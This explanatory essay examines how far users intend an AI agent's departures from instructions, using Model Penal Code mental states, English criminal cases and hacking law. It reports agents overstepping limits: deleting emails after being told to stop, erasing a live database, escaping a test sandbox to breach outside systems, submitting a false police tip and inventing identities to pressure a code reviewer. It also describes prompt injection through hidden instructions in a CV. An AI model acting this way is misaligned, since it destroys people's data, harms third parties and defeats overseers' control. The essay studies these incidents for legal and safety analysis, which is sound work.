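# Did the user intend it? Attributing intent when an AI system departs from its instructions

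## What it means to intend something an AI system did

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, files or a web browser. A user, who may be a person or an organisation, gives the agent an instruction. A developer trained the model, and a deployer offers it in a product. Agents sometimes do things that their users did not ask for or had forbidden. Such a departure is a *divergence*, and it raises the question of how far courts, companies and injured third parties should treat the user as having intended the result.

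People have long asked similar questions about employees and machines. Unlike an ordinary machine, an AI agent chooses how to do its job, but it has no legally recognised mind for a court to examine, as an employee does. Computer-misuse laws still apply when software performs the act, as TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* points out, but concepts such as knowledge and intention are hard to apply to the agent itself. Where an offence requires a state of mind, a court has to look for it in a human.

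### The storage case

Suppose a user tells an agent to cut a firm's cloud storage bill. The agent finds a large archive that nobody has opened for years and deletes it, which lowers the bill. But the archive belonged to a client who had no other copy.

The story has three versions. In the first, the user set no limits. In the second, the user wrote "delete nothing without asking". In the third, the user set no limits but ran the agent after twice seeing it delete files without asking. In all three, the agent runs the same command and the client loses the same archive, and only the user's words and knowledge differ.

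### Why one instruction can lead to different actions

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, and the software around it draws one according to those probabilities. An agent's commands are text too, so a draw can determine whether the next command lists a folder or deletes it. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws something other than the most likely token. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely one, which in theory makes every run identical.

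In practice, runs differ even at temperature zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks and found such variation, which they attributed to rounding in the arithmetic, parallel hardware and the way servers batch requests. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens matched. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file and ended with a patch in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and repaired the fault. Once one token differs, all the later probabilities shift, which changes the files the agent opens and the output it reads next.

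Variation between runs has a large effect on outcomes. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the result depended on the run for more than a third of the tasks. Results vary more on longer tasks. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in office software, one model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Variation was greatest on tasks that crossed several applications, because an early difference can compound over more decisions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) likewise reports that four models, including Claude and GPT-5, took more varied routes through longer tasks. Variation also occurs outside laboratory tests. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) describes a company's deployed document-search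 system that can take different steps and reach a different answer when the same query is run twice.

If an agent has a probability *p* of making a stray deletion at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one stray deletion in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a thousand, the probability over 200 steps is about 18%. Real steps are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but a user who has watched one clean run has learned less about the next than they might think.

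Mukherjee and Chang argue in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) that separating human from machine contributions is often impossible, and that the law may have to treat the two as equivalent. Their reason is that the user sets the goal, but the agent's steps vary by chance and may even contradict explicit guidance, for instance by using sources other than the ones the user specified. Their conclusion is plausible for a text that a person and an agent have reworked together over many rounds. It fits the storage case less well, because a log would show who typed the instruction and which command removed the archive, though not what the user had in mind.

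### Where divergences come from

Chance explains why runs differ, but not why some of them go beyond the user's *authorisation*, the set of actions the user has allowed in words, by settings or by clear implication. Two papers test for this without considering what the user privately wanted. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action "overeager" when it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and either changes something on the system or reads from a place listed beforehand as sensitive. Authorisation can also change during a job. Under the scoring rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a user who answers "yes, go ahead" to a proposed extension resets the scope, and whatever the agent then does within the new scope does not count against it.

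Divergence seems to come most often from a vague goal that leaves the means open. Qu and colleagues gave four agent products a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, and one was an old-looking backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products destroyed the backup. The storage case without limits is similar, since deleting the archive does cut the bill. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, argue that users cannot solve this simply by writing better instructions, because an instruction is an imperfect proxy for what its author means, and listing every constraint would defeat the purpose of giving orders in plain language.

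A user may instead state a limit, which the agent then ignores or loses. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a long job fills that space, the software replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the limit. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user's next message repeated the limit, so loss of the limit cannot explain those deletions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that in real coding sessions summaries drop instructions about how to work and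 what to leave alone about six times more often than descriptions of what to build. They suggest that an agent can recover the goal by rereading its own files, whereas a prohibition usually exists only in the conversation. A user's records may therefore show the instruction "delete nothing without asking" even though the agent no longer had it when it acted.

Side effects are different again, because the agent does something the user allowed, but that action also causes harm. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a user wanted an account with restricted access to a machine. The agent edited the remote-login settings, as the job required, and in doing so turned on password logins for the entire system. In the storage case, the agent might move old folders to a cheaper tier, where an automatic rule erases anything past a certain age. The agent would have lost the archive without issuing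 a command to delete it.

Finally, somebody else's text can redirect the agent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A job applicant can hide an instruction in a CV to approve the candidate, and the model may follow it. An instruction in one of the firm's stored files could likewise lead the agent to delete the archive. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

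Jones and colleagues exclude such attacks from their category of "unintended behavior", along with plain slips such as clicking Delete instead of Save. The exclusion makes sense for studying model safety, but it matters less for deciding what the user intended. Someone who wanted the file kept did not intend its loss, whether the agent misread the instruction or clicked the wrong button.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

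"Intent" is an imprecise word, and American criminal law's standard way of making it more precise comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt. The Code replaces words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously", with four mental states, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists from most to least culpable. Section 2.02 defines them, and UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reproduces the text. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), these culpability provisions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code. New Hampshire's enacted version appears in the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*.

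A person has **purpose** as to a result when causing it is their "conscious object". The Code adds that "intentionally" means purposely, so no weaker mental state counts as intent under the Code. On the facts given, none of the three storage users had this purpose; they wanted a smaller bill. A user who had quarrelled with the client, hoped the archive would vanish and kept the instruction vague for that reason would have had it. The agent would still have gone beyond its instruction, but the user would have wanted it to.

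**Knowledge** of a result means awareness that it is practically certain to follow, whether or not the person wants it. Two earlier deletions do not make a third practically certain unless the agent deletes files nearly every time. For an existing fact, the Code requires only awareness of a high probability, unless the person actually believes the fact to be false. The Code applies its mental states to each element of an offence separately, and in the storage case the destruction of the data and its ownership are two elements. So a user who realises that most of the firm's old archives are probably clients' property may "know" whose archive this is without knowing that the agent will delete it.

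**Recklessness** is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where ignoring it is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. The user who had seen two unasked deletions is the clearest candidate, but the judgment depends on how often the agent had run, since two deletions in three runs are a much stronger warning than two in five hundred. It also depends on what the user did next, such as making a backup or removing the agent's power to delete. The user who wrote "delete nothing without asking" is harder to classify. Writing the limit shows that the user had thought of the danger, which recklessness requires, but it is also a precaution against that danger. This user would probably be reckless only if they knew that the agent tends to lose such limits.

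A person is **negligent** if they should have noticed the risk and their failure to notice it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. This is the most likely charge against the user who set no limits. Whether it holds depends on what an ordinary user of agents can be expected to know, and on whether a glance at the agent's permissions would have revealed the danger.

These distinctions can determine whether a user is guilty. When an offence names no mental state, section 2.02(3) requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, so negligence is not enough. Under a hypothetical statute that punished destroying another person's data without naming a mental state, the user who had watched two deletions could be guilty without having intended anything in the Code's sense, while the user who was only careless would not be guilty.

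### Intent, blame and payment

Whether the user intended the result depends on what the user had in mind. Deciding whether the user is to blame also requires a standard of conduct to judge the user against. A court can order someone to pay without finding either intent or blame. Discussions of AI agents often confuse intent, blame and liability. In *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it commits insider trading. The post argues that the user is not liable because they did not intend to commit a crime. A reply objects that the user would "almost certainly" be liable in a civil court, and perhaps in a criminal one if the offence covers serious negligence. The reply describes the law better, at least in outline, because liability does not always require intent.

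The answers about intent, blame and liability can differ in the storage case too. The user who ignored two warnings may deserve blame for a loss they never wanted. If a contract made the firm liable for any loss of the client's data, the firm would owe money even if its user had taken every sensible precaution. And a user who did want the archive gone might owe nothing if the client had a second copy.

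According to Just Security, a law and policy site, criminal liability generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, because society mostly reserves punishment for deliberate conduct. However, section 2.05 of the Code allows for offences that require no mental state.

Whether a claim for damages requires intent depends on the kind of claim. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives fraud as a wrong that does, so someone who says something false but honestly believes it has not committed fraud. A manufacturer, by contrast, must pay for physical harm from a defective product whatever it intended. One workshop participant proposed treating the AI system as an employee and the user as its employer, who would then have to pay whatever the user intended. Another replied that intent would still matter, because whether a wrong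 has occurred at all often depends on what the employee intended, and the employee here would be a machine.

Companies that host models make their own decisions about harmful agents, outside of court. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026) propose a way to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. The vendor could then warn the account holder, or slow, suspend or terminate the agent. They classify incidents by whether the person who deployed the agent sought the harm, and treat that person's responsibility for it as a separate question. They divide unsought harms into failures of the agent, of the person who set it up, and of the environment, which includes text planted by an attacker.

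How a vendor classifies an incident affects what happens next. If it records the lost archive as misuse by a person, it has a reason to close the account, but if the system actually dropped a limit, other users will meet the same fault. If it records a deliberate deletion as a failure of the model, it may work on retraining while the person responsible keeps access. It is not always clear which category applies. Chocron and colleagues class a misread goal as a failure of the agent and an overbroad mandate as a failure of whoever deployed it, and a deletion that follows the instruction "cut the storage bill" could be either.

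### Four views of the user's intent

One view is that users intend only what they wanted or knew would happen, so even a very careless user did not intend an outcome they didn't expect. A second is that users are responsible for the departures they could foresee, whether or not the law calls that intent. A third, borrowed from the law on employers and on legal agents (people who act for a principal), is that the AI agent's act counts as the user's own. A fourth is that intent is divided among the developer, deployer and user, because each of them shaped what the agent was likely to do.

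## How agents have gone beyond their instructions, and how often

The facts are given in the storage case, but after a real incident someone has to find out what the user asked for, what they already knew about the agent, and what they did when they discovered the result.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent access to her email. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's files, accounts and messages. Yue asked it to look through the inbox and propose emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (from her posts, reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting anyway. Over about three minutes Yue asked what it was doing, told it to stop and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running a loop to clear out everything old. She could not stop it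 from her phone. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she had to run to the computer and kill every process there.

Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had tried the agent for weeks in a small test inbox, where it behaved well. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its configuration files, according to a reply of hers in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her explanation was that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her limit in the process. The compaction experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used nearly the same instruction, makes this plausible. But a lost limit does not explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, unless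 the software held her messages back while the loop was running.

Yue clearly did not intend the deletions, since she had forbidden them and tried to stop them within minutes. She accepted some blame and called the episode a "rookie mistake", but it is less clear what the mistake was. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so no number of weeks watching the agent there could have revealed this fault.

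### The PocketOS database

In April 2026 a coding agent erased the live database of the company PocketOS without asking anyone for confirmation. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude. According to Qu and colleagues' summary of the case, it was working on a migration, moving a system from one setup to another. The backups were lost too, because they were on the same storage volume as the database. Jer Crane of PocketOS wrote publicly that the deletion took nine seconds.

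As in Yue's case, losing the data was not the user's purpose, since nobody orders a migration for that reason. But Yue asked only for suggestions and ruled out action, while a migration requires an agent to change things and often to remove old copies. Part of the danger also had nothing to do with AI, because anyone who looked at the storage could have seen that one deletion would delete the backups too.

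### A mail account reset with approval

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. The agents had their own email accounts and unrestricted access to the machines they ran on. One researcher gave an agent a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. When the agent revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password.

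The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. When she kept pressing, it searched for other ways and proposed resetting the whole mail account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when it checked with her. It then wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the mail provider's server.

The researcher knew that the reset was drastic and agreed to it twice, so although it looks like a wild overreaction to a request to delete one email, she can hardly call it a departure from what she had allowed. But she did not own the agent. Its owner had agreed to nothing, and he lost a mail setup that had taken a long time to install. He responded, "You broke my toy", and then reinstalled it by hand.

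One person had therefore permitted the act and another had not. If, in the storage case, a visiting contractor had typed the instruction and twice confirmed that the archive should be deleted, the firm could say that it never authorised the deletion, but the contractor could not deny having wanted it. Any rule that attributes the agent's act to "the user" has to specify which of them is the user.

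### When the developer is the user

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page gave no description of the killer.

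According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send in anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit ordinary forms. It is therefore debatable whether the model departed from its instructions when it sent the tip. Filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page that has one, and a false tip is "destructive" only on a broad reading of the word. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) still treats the action as unintended, and classes it with other cases of sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. The prohibitions support Anthropic's account of what it wanted. They also show that the company had thought about harm to real websites but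 had overlooked an easy way to cause it.

The police marked the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, notified the agencies whose websites its models had affected, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

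In the more serious case that month, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This happened during internal tests of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could really do. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. One heading in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is "Difficult tasks without a safe exit", which suggests that the company attributes part of the problem to the tasks it set.

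OpenAI had some warning before the breakout. In May its agents had used an internal software store in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July agents compromised the same system and caused an outage. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. An organisation that misses a warning may be careless, but one whose staff saw the warning and continued looks more like the storage user who had watched two deletions. In a large company it may also be hard to say whose awareness counts.

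Hugging Face reported the break-in before anyone outside OpenAI knew the cause. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI published its technical report five weeks later. A lawsuit and a Senate hearing followed the break-in.

In both the police-tip case and the Hugging Face case, the company that gave the instruction had also trained the model. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the tasks, chose the tools and held the records of earlier runs, so they cannot argue, as an ordinary customer could, that somebody else sold them a system whose behavior they had no way to study. The intent also cannot be divided among developer, deployer and user, because in each case one company was all three.

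A developer can also give an agent false information about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. An agent that attacks a target in such a test may be following its instructions, and the mistake is in what the testers believed about the target.

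### A setting in place of an instruction

The question of what the user intended also arises when an AI system only generates content. In August 2025 Jess Weatherbed of The Verge tried the video feature of Grok, the AI system made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Weatherbed asked for pictures of Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella festival, picked one and chose the preset labelled "spicy" to turn it into a video. The video showed Swift tearing off most of her clothes. Weatherbed had not asked for nudity, and other videos made with the same preset showed only suggestive movement.

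Here the user's choice of setting was part of the instruction, and the setting's meaning was vague. Someone who selects "spicy" has asked for something sexual, or at least risked it, but has not obviously asked for a real person to undress. xAI chose both the label and what it would make the model do. The company's acceptable-use policy at the time banned pornographic depictions of real people, so its own preset could lead a user to break its rules.

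The clearest company statement on users' responsibility came later and concerned different conduct. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real women at users' request, X, the social network that offers Grok, announced that anyone who prompted it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content. The rule is reasonable for users who ask for such images, but it does not cover users who get them without asking.

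### How often agents overstep in tests

Incidents become public because they are striking or embarrassing, so they cannot show how often agents depart from their instructions. To measure that, researchers give many agents the same tasks and count the departures.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built the broadest of these tests, AuthorizationBench, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They started from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instruction, collected from news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. For each case they wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and the action that went beyond the instruction. They then rebuilt the case as a working task with simulated email, files and other services.

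The team made another 242 tasks by changing one feature of an existing task, such as the setting (from an office to a hospital), the harm that overstepping would do, or the pressure on the agent. Some pressures came from the user, such as a vague request or an instruction that no longer applied. Others came from the environment, such as a permitted route with more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or text planted by an attacker. The agent could finish all 286 tasks without overstepping, but no technical barrier prevented it from overstepping. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered where the limit was.

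The team ran each of the 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, inside three harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness.

A language model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with it in 97 about whether the agent had overstepped. In one run where they disagreed, a user had asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. Although the test's designers had written down the limits in advance, the human thought the extra details went beyond the instruction, while the model classified them as harmless context.

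Completing the task did not indicate whether the agent had stayed within its limits. Among the 6,327 runs that finished the job, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, almost the same share as in all runs, and the completion and overstepping rates were uncorrelated across the 24 combinations. This matters because users often see only the finished job. The overstepping rate was also nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

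On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under a benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%). Developers train models to resist planted commands, which may explain part of the gap, since a vague request or a convenient shortcut looks like normal work. Given these rates, a user whose agent has overstepped cannot assume that an outsider was to blame.

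Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The link remained after the team adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. It does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the tasks in which agents ask may differ from those in which they don't. The simulated user was also unusually reliable, since it refused every out-of-scope proposal and never tired of being asked. By contrast, the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* said yes twice when she was consulted.

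### What changes the rate

Qu and colleagues, whose folder-tidying task appeared in the previous section, tested coding agents on 500 scenarios in about 7,500 runs. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, the company's own coding product, but in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which in their setup asked before continuing. They conclude that the software around the model matters more than the model itself.

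AuthorizationBench does not support this. It tested three harnesses, including OpenHands, and their rates ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7%, a narrower spread than between models. The two teams used different tasks and configured the software differently, so OpenHands's low rate in the earlier test may have come from a setting rather than the product itself. If so, whoever controls that setting, sometimes the user, has considerable influence over what the agent does.

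Qu and colleagues also tested whether stating what the agent may do helps. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a passage stating the scope of the user's consent. In Claude Code, removing the passage raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. GLM-4.6's rate rose from zero to 17.1%. The effect was much smaller in the main set of scenarios, where many other features also varied. For GLM-4.6, it was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating limits seems worthwhile, but users shouldn't expect it to work as reliably as the small experiment suggests.

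Their percentages are probably somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had marked as overstepping were fine. These false alarms all came from one type of scenario, and the scoring missed no real cases in that sample.

A follow-up test, *SNARE* (2026), found overstepping in 19.51% of harmless requests over 10,000 runs. In one scenario the user asked only to move an old database to a new layout, and all four agents shown leaked live passwords. The similarity to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% is not evidence that the two tests measure the same underlying quantity, because *SNARE* uses scenarios designed to draw the behaviour out, and a different design would have produced a different rate.

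### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its cases by accident on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a system where agents were attempting a hacking exercise against a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, records 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

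The actions occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining models took none. The nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent observations, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

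AISI had created unusual conditions by allowing internet access, so that agents could download tools, and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible within the rules, although agents sometimes overstepped with correct instructions too. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI says such an instruction had not previously seemed necessary for models trained to behave well, and admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. AISI, an expert user, did not want what happened, but it had considered a related danger and accepted it.

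### Why these are not rates in daily use

Zhang and colleagues' results do not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. All 286 of their tasks are derived from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and 118 contain an attacker's text, a far higher share than in an ordinary working day. Qu and colleagues selected their scenarios even more directly. They wrote scripts that imitate a cautious agent and an overeager one, and kept a scenario only if the overeager script triggered more of its traps. Many everyday requests would have failed that check because they give an agent no opportunity to overstep, so the result does not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

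The effect of this selection is easy to work out. Let *s* be the share of a user's tasks that contain a temptation like those in the tests, *t* the rate of overstepping on such tasks, and *u* the rate on all others. The overall rate is then

*st* + (1 − *s*)*u*.

Suppose agents go beyond their instructions in 19.2% of tasks that contain such a temptation (*t*) and in none of the others (*u*). If one task in fifty contains the temptation, the overall rate is about 0.4%. If half do, it is 9.6%. The overall rate would be about one in five only if every task contained it. None of these studies measures the share of tasks that do (*s*), which will differ between users.

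Other features of the tests lower the figures. AuthorizationBench counts only the actions its designers listed, so an agent that oversteps in another way passes. Its runs stop after five minutes or 35 turns, which leaves little time for faults that build up over a long job, like the one that emptied part of Yue's inbox. The everyday rate therefore can't be estimated simply by lowering the test rate.

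Developers' monitoring gives much lower rates than testing does, but it counts different things. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Mythos Preview, reports a destructive-action rate of 18–25% in one coding test, in which the testers had written the start of the model's response. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and a long job can involve hundreds. At 200 completions per job, a rate just under 0.01% could mean that up to 2% of jobs include at least one such event.

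Anthropic has also searched about 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known and nothing else as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it did not cover the right files. Most of the agents in the larger search may have had no route to a real system, so four in 481 million may understate how often agents with such a route break in. The search was also only for serious break-ins, so it does not show how often agents delete emails or add extra attachments without permission.

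The most useful evidence of what a particular user should have expected would be that user's own record with the same agent on similar work. A firm that has agents clear out old files every night is much closer to the test conditions than a firm that uses them only to summarise documents, where they have few chances to destroy anything.

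## The view that intent stops at what the user wanted or knew would happen

On the narrowest of the four views, a user intended a divergence only if they wanted it or knew that it would happen. The law generally punishes intentional offences more heavily than careless ones because the offender chose the harm. The storage user who set no limits chose a smaller bill, which the agent could have achieved in many ways. The user did not choose to delete the client's archive and did not know about the deletion until afterwards.

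The law of attempts supports this view. A person who tries to commit a crime and fails can be guilty of an attempt, which in English and American law generally requires intent. Suppose ten users with the same thoughts each tell an agent to "cut the storage bill". One agent deletes a client's archive, and the other nine delete only rubbish. If the first user intended to destroy the client's data, so did the other nine, because their states of mind were identical. They would all be guilty of attempting to destroy it, which is absurd. Nor can the deletion create the intent afterwards, because intent has to exist when the person acts.

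The unlucky user may still be to blame. All ten users may have been careless, and the law often punishes carelessness, or makes people pay for it, only when it does damage.

Using a machine does not protect a user who chose the result. If a user deliberately sends an agent to break into a system, courts will probably treat the agent as a tool and the break-in as the user's intentional act, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). The same goes for a user who leaves the choice to the agent but approves the harm in advance. Under section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose is generally still a purpose. A user who writes "delete the client's archive if you can't reach the target any other way" therefore has the purpose of deleting it, but one who writes "do whatever it takes" without thinking about the archive does not.

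### Results that are certain but unwanted

Lawyers often illustrate unwanted but intended results with a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance on the cargo. He may wish the passengers could survive, but he knows they will die if his plan works. English law allows a jury to find that he intended to kill them. This is called oblique intent, and the leading case is *R v Woollin* (1998).

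Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the child died. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the boy. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that this test was too broad and replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. It ruled that a jury may find intent in such a case only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realised that it was.

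The jury may find intent on that basis but does not have to, as the Court of Appeal explained in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). Under the Model Penal Code's "practically certain" test, which sets nearly the same standard, the bomber kills knowingly but not purposely. Killing knowingly is enough for murder but not for an offence that requires purpose.

None of the three storage users meets either standard. The user who set no limits did not think about the archive at all. The user who wrote "delete nothing without asking" expected the opposite of what happened, and it would be strange to convict someone of intentionally causing a result that they had forbidden. The user who had watched two deletions is closer. If those two came from ten runs, the user had reason to expect roughly a one-in-five chance of another. That is a substantial risk, but it is exactly what the Lords held to be insufficient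 in *Woollin*. (A firm that runs the same agent every night for a year faces a much higher chance of at least one deletion, which raises a separate problem.)

The conclusion changes if the goal leaves the agent no alternative. Suppose the archive accounts for 90% of the bill, the storage company offers no cheaper tier, and a user who knows all this orders the agent to cut the bill by 80%. Deleting everything else would save only 10%, so the agent can succeed only by removing the archive. The user may regret the loss and never mention the archive, but they are in the same position as the bomber, because the agent has no other means to choose.

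### When intent carries over to another victim

A defendant sometimes intends one harm and causes another. In *R v Latimer* (1886), a man swung his belt at someone in a pub, and it glanced off and badly cut a woman standing nearby. The court upheld his conviction for wounding her, although he had not meant to touch her. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, an intention to injure one person can count as an intention to injure whoever the blow hits.

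*R v Pembliton* (1874) limits the doctrine of transferred intent. Pembliton threw a stone at people he had been fighting in the street, missed them and broke a large window behind them. The jury found that he meant to hit the people but not to break the window. The court quashed his conviction for malicious damage because an intention to injure a person does not transfer to property. Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code has a similar rule for results that differ from the intended one only because they affect a different person or different property.

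If a user orders an agent to destroy a competitor's archive and it destroys a client's archive by mistake, the user's intent carries over, as it did in *Latimer*. The case is closer to *Pembliton* if the user orders the agent to read the competitor's private email and it wipes the account, because spying and destruction are different harms.

The doctrine does not affect the three storage users, because none of them started with a criminal intention that could transfer. Even a user who wanted the firm's own old files deleted was planning something lawful. In *R v Smith* (1974), a tenant tore out panels he had installed himself, not realising they had legally become the landlord's. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for criminal damage because he had honestly believed he was damaging his own property. A user who thought every old archive belonged to the firm could make the same argument.

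### Hacking law and agents that break in by themselves

American hacking law is a good test of this view because its main offences require intent, and agents have now broken into real systems without anyone telling them to. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information, in the wording quoted by Lawfare, a legal analysis site. A prosecutor therefore has to identify a person who accessed the computer and prove that the access was both unauthorised and intentional.

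A recent ruling addresses who accesses a computer when an AI agent acts for a user. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon at a user's request. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted an order against Perplexity because Amazon was unlikely to win. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reason, that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the users themselves accessed Amazon's computers, through their own browsers.

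The judges also worried that a broader reading of the statute could "expose users themselves to criminal liability" merely for browsing with an AI assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September. The decision covers only access under the hacking statutes and the way this particular product works.

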